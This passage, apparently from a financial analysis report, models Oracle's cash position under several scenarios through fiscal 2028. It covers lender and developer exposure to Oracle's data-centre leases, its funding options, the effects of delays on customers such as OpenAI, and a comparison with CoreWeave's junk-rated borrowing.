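| Operating cash, as last year | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| Remaining customer money | 12.0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Capital expenditure | -64.0 | -64.0 | -64.0 | -64.0 |
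| Dividends | -4.6 | -4.6 | -4.6 | -4.6 |
| Debt repaid from cash | 0 | 0 | -5.0 | -5.0 |
| Cash at the end of May 2027 | 23.6 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 6.6 |

Oracle gets through all four cases without drawing on its $10 billion revolving credit facility. A closed bond market hurts Oracle less than customer delays do, because Oracle has already sold the bonds it planned to sell this year.

In the worst case, posting the $7 billion of collateral for its Wisconsin campus in cash would leave Oracle with no cash, and it would have to borrow from banks. A spending overrun is also quite possible. The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026) reports that Oracle spent $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026 against a target of $50 billion. A similar overrun this year would cost about $10 billion more.

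Fiscal 2028 would be harder to fund. S&P's July forecasts put Oracle's free cash flow at about -$42 billion in fiscal 2027 and -$25 billion in fiscal 2028. If both were right, Oracle would have about $15 billion left in May 2027 and would run out of money during the following year. Even if it refinanced all its maturing debt, it would be about $16 billion short by May 2028, after paying $6.2 billion in dividends. The revolving credit would cover $10 billion of that shortfall.

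Oracle denies any such gap. In a statement of 20 November, it said that its financing for the OpenAI contract was in place, including credit from suppliers, and that any further talks with suppliers were "just additional options". Oracle published the statement a minute after the stock market closed and did not say which media reports it was rebutting, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026).

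Both forecasts could have been reasonable when they were made. S&P made its forecast before the October plan, and Oracle may since have persuaded customers and suppliers to carry more of the cost. Starting from the $23.6 billion in the table, Oracle could get through fiscal 2028 without raising new money if its deficit that year stayed below about $17 billion. Oracle's forecast of positive free cash flow from December 2027 makes that plausible, but the company would have to finish many buildings on time.

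### How developers and banks depend on Oracle

A developer usually has little to offer a lender except the building and Oracle's promise to pay rent. The building is worth much less without a tenant, so the lender mostly relies on Oracle's rent. If Oracle became riskier, lenders would want a higher interest rate or lend a smaller share of the cost.

On a campus with $10 billion of debt, one more percentage point of interest costs $100 million a year. Who pays depends on how far along the project is. A developer that has already sold long-term notes pays nothing extra unless the notes are tied to Oracle's rating. A developer with only a short-term construction loan must refinance it when the building is finished, and if the rent is already fixed, the higher rate comes out of its profit. For a campus with no signed lease, the developer would ask Oracle for more rent.

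Developers caught in the middle are the most likely to stop work. Oracle needs them to finish, because it has already signed leases on their buildings.

Banks also face the risk that several projects with different owners may all depend on Oracle's rent. A bank with loans to five of them could lose money on all five if Oracle stopped paying. Some banks were already buying credit default swaps on Oracle in late 2025 to reduce this risk. Insuring $1 billion of Oracle's debt then cost about $14 million a year, and by 4 December 2026 it cost $38.5 million. A $1 billion construction loan that earns 2.5 percentage points over the bank's own cost of funds makes $25 million a year, so the bank would now lose money if it insured the full amount. Banks would have to charge more, find other lenders to share the loan or turn the project down.

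A large investor may have withdrawn from one project while all three agencies still rated Oracle at least two notches above junk. Ranganathan cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, had backed out of funding a $10 billion data centre meant for OpenAI. The newspaper said Blue Owl was worried about Oracle's spending commitments and rising debt, but Blue Owl told Reuters that its decision was unrelated to Oracle's debt.

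The denial should carry some weight, though an investor that hopes to do more business with Oracle would be unlikely to criticise its finances in public. The project, the Michigan campus, went ahead with Blackstone's backing despite one investor's departure. After a fall to junk, however, several investors might leave at once, and their replacements could choose which projects to fund.

### Oracle's options

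If Oracle did run short, it could sell more shares, pay a lower dividend, sell assets or build more slowly.

| Option | What it could provide | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sell shares at $116 | $10 billion for every 86 million shares, or 2.8% of the company | Breaks the October ceiling |
| Stop the dividend | $6.2 billion a year | Covers less than a month of capital expenditure |
| Sell software businesses | Depends on the business | Gives up steady cash |
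| Cut capital expenditure by 10% | About $9 billion a year | Delays revenue while rent and interest continue |

Oracle would most likely sell shares, because it has already raised money from shareholders three times in 2026. The lower the share price, the more this would dilute existing owners. Raising $16 billion would take 138 million new shares at $116, or 276 million at half that price, which is almost 9% of the company. That would be expensive but possible, so a low share price would be a poor reason to halt construction.

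Stopping the dividend would be quicker and need no buyer. Oracle might still resist it, partly because Larry Ellison, who owned about two-fifths of the shares in 2025, would lose the most income. After a fall to junk, lenders would surely argue that a company that cannot pay for its buildings should not be sending $6 billion a year to shareholders.

Oracle has fewer assets to sell than its size suggests. It raised money in fiscal 2026 by selling its Ampere chip business and its warrants in Bloom Energy, a maker of fuel cells, and it cannot sell data centres that it leases. Its software businesses would attract buyers, and selling one could lower Oracle's leverage if the price was high enough. The company in the earlier example had $176 billion of debt and $40 billion of EBITDA, a ratio of 4.4. If it sold a business with $1 billion of EBITDA for $12 billion and used the money to repay debt,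 the ratio would fall to 4.2. But such a sale would make Oracle even more dependent on AI customers, which S&P already sees as a weakness.

Oracle is already committed to much of the cost of its data centres, so building more slowly would save only part of it. Oracle can put off buying chips, but it would still pay rent on buildings that earn nothing in the meantime. On the Michigan campus, its rent starts on a fixed date whether or not the building is ready. If the $260 billion of future leases is spread evenly over 17 years, the rent will average about $15 billion a year. Leaving a tenth of that space empty for six months would waste about $770 million in rent.

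It would be much cheaper for Oracle to stop signing contracts that need its own money. It could delay sites without a lease or a customer and finish those on which rent was about to start. That would hurt Oracle's growth after 2028 more than its revenue before then.

### What a delay would mean for customers

A delay would affect OpenAI most. Its contract averages $60 billion a year, or $5 billion a month, so a three-month delay to a tenth of the capacity would put off about $1.5 billion of computing. The effect would depend on which campus was late. Oracle said on 20 November that the Abilene campus, where OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model, was nearly complete. The next campus, at Shackelford in Texas, had all its permits and was weeks away from receiving its first racks of Nvidia chips. A funding problem in 2027 would probably delay later sites rather than these two.

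OpenAI might benefit from a short delay. It would have fewer chips for training models and serving users, but it would also put off very large bills at a time when its revenue is reportedly short of its goal. Oracle would still owe its landlords rent, so a delay could make its credit worse even if both companies agreed to it.

Neither company has published what OpenAI could do if capacity arrived very late, but large supply contracts often allow the buyer to claim money back or eventually cancel. OpenAI could also rent from Microsoft, CoreWeave or others if they had spare capacity. Oracle might then lose some of the $664 billion backlog that its lenders are counting on.

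Smaller AI customers might have to wait longer for chips, especially if Oracle prioritized its biggest contracts. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of capacity between June and August, so losing even one quarter at that pace would leave a large shortfall. Companies that use Oracle for databases or accounting would notice the delays much less, because their services mostly run on equipment already in place.

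### The example of CoreWeave

The best evidence that a company can keep building data centres with a junk rating is CoreWeave, an AI computing company. CoreWeave has been rated junk since the agencies first graded it in 2025, and insuring its debt against default costs more than three times as much as insuring Oracle's. It still spent more than $10 billion on equipment and data centres in 2025, and Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) lists it with Oracle, Meta and Google as a heavy borrower for AI.

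CoreWeave relies on loans secured on its chips and its customers' contracts. A subsidiary signs up a customer, borrows to buy the chips and repays the loan from what the customer pays. If the customer stops paying, the lender can take the chips. In July 2025 CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan of this kind to serve OpenAI, at four percentage points over SOFR. When a developer was late finishing a building that autumn, the affected customer agreed to a later schedule and CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract.

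Oracle could borrow in the same way, and unlike CoreWeave, it has a software business that brings in cash whatever happens to AI. Lenders that finance CoreWeave's chips would probably finance Oracle's too.

The comparison with CoreWeave is weaker on size, because Oracle expects to spend about $70 billion of its own money this year, equal to 27 loans like the one CoreWeave arranged for OpenAI. Oracle's existing lenders would also object to it pledging chips to new lenders. They have no claim on particular assets, so each pledged chip would leave less for them in a bankruptcy. Their bonds would probably fall in price, and the rating agencies might downgrade them further.

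CoreWeave's position has also worsened. In October, Sirois wrote of its "stumble", and by late November the price of its default insurance implied that it was more likely than not to default within five years. Its first years with a junk rating came during a boom, when lenders were eager to finance chips. Lenders would probably still finance Oracle's chips after a downgrade caused by too much spending. If the cause was OpenAI's failure to pay, they would have little reason to do so, because OpenAI's payments were supposed to repay the loans.
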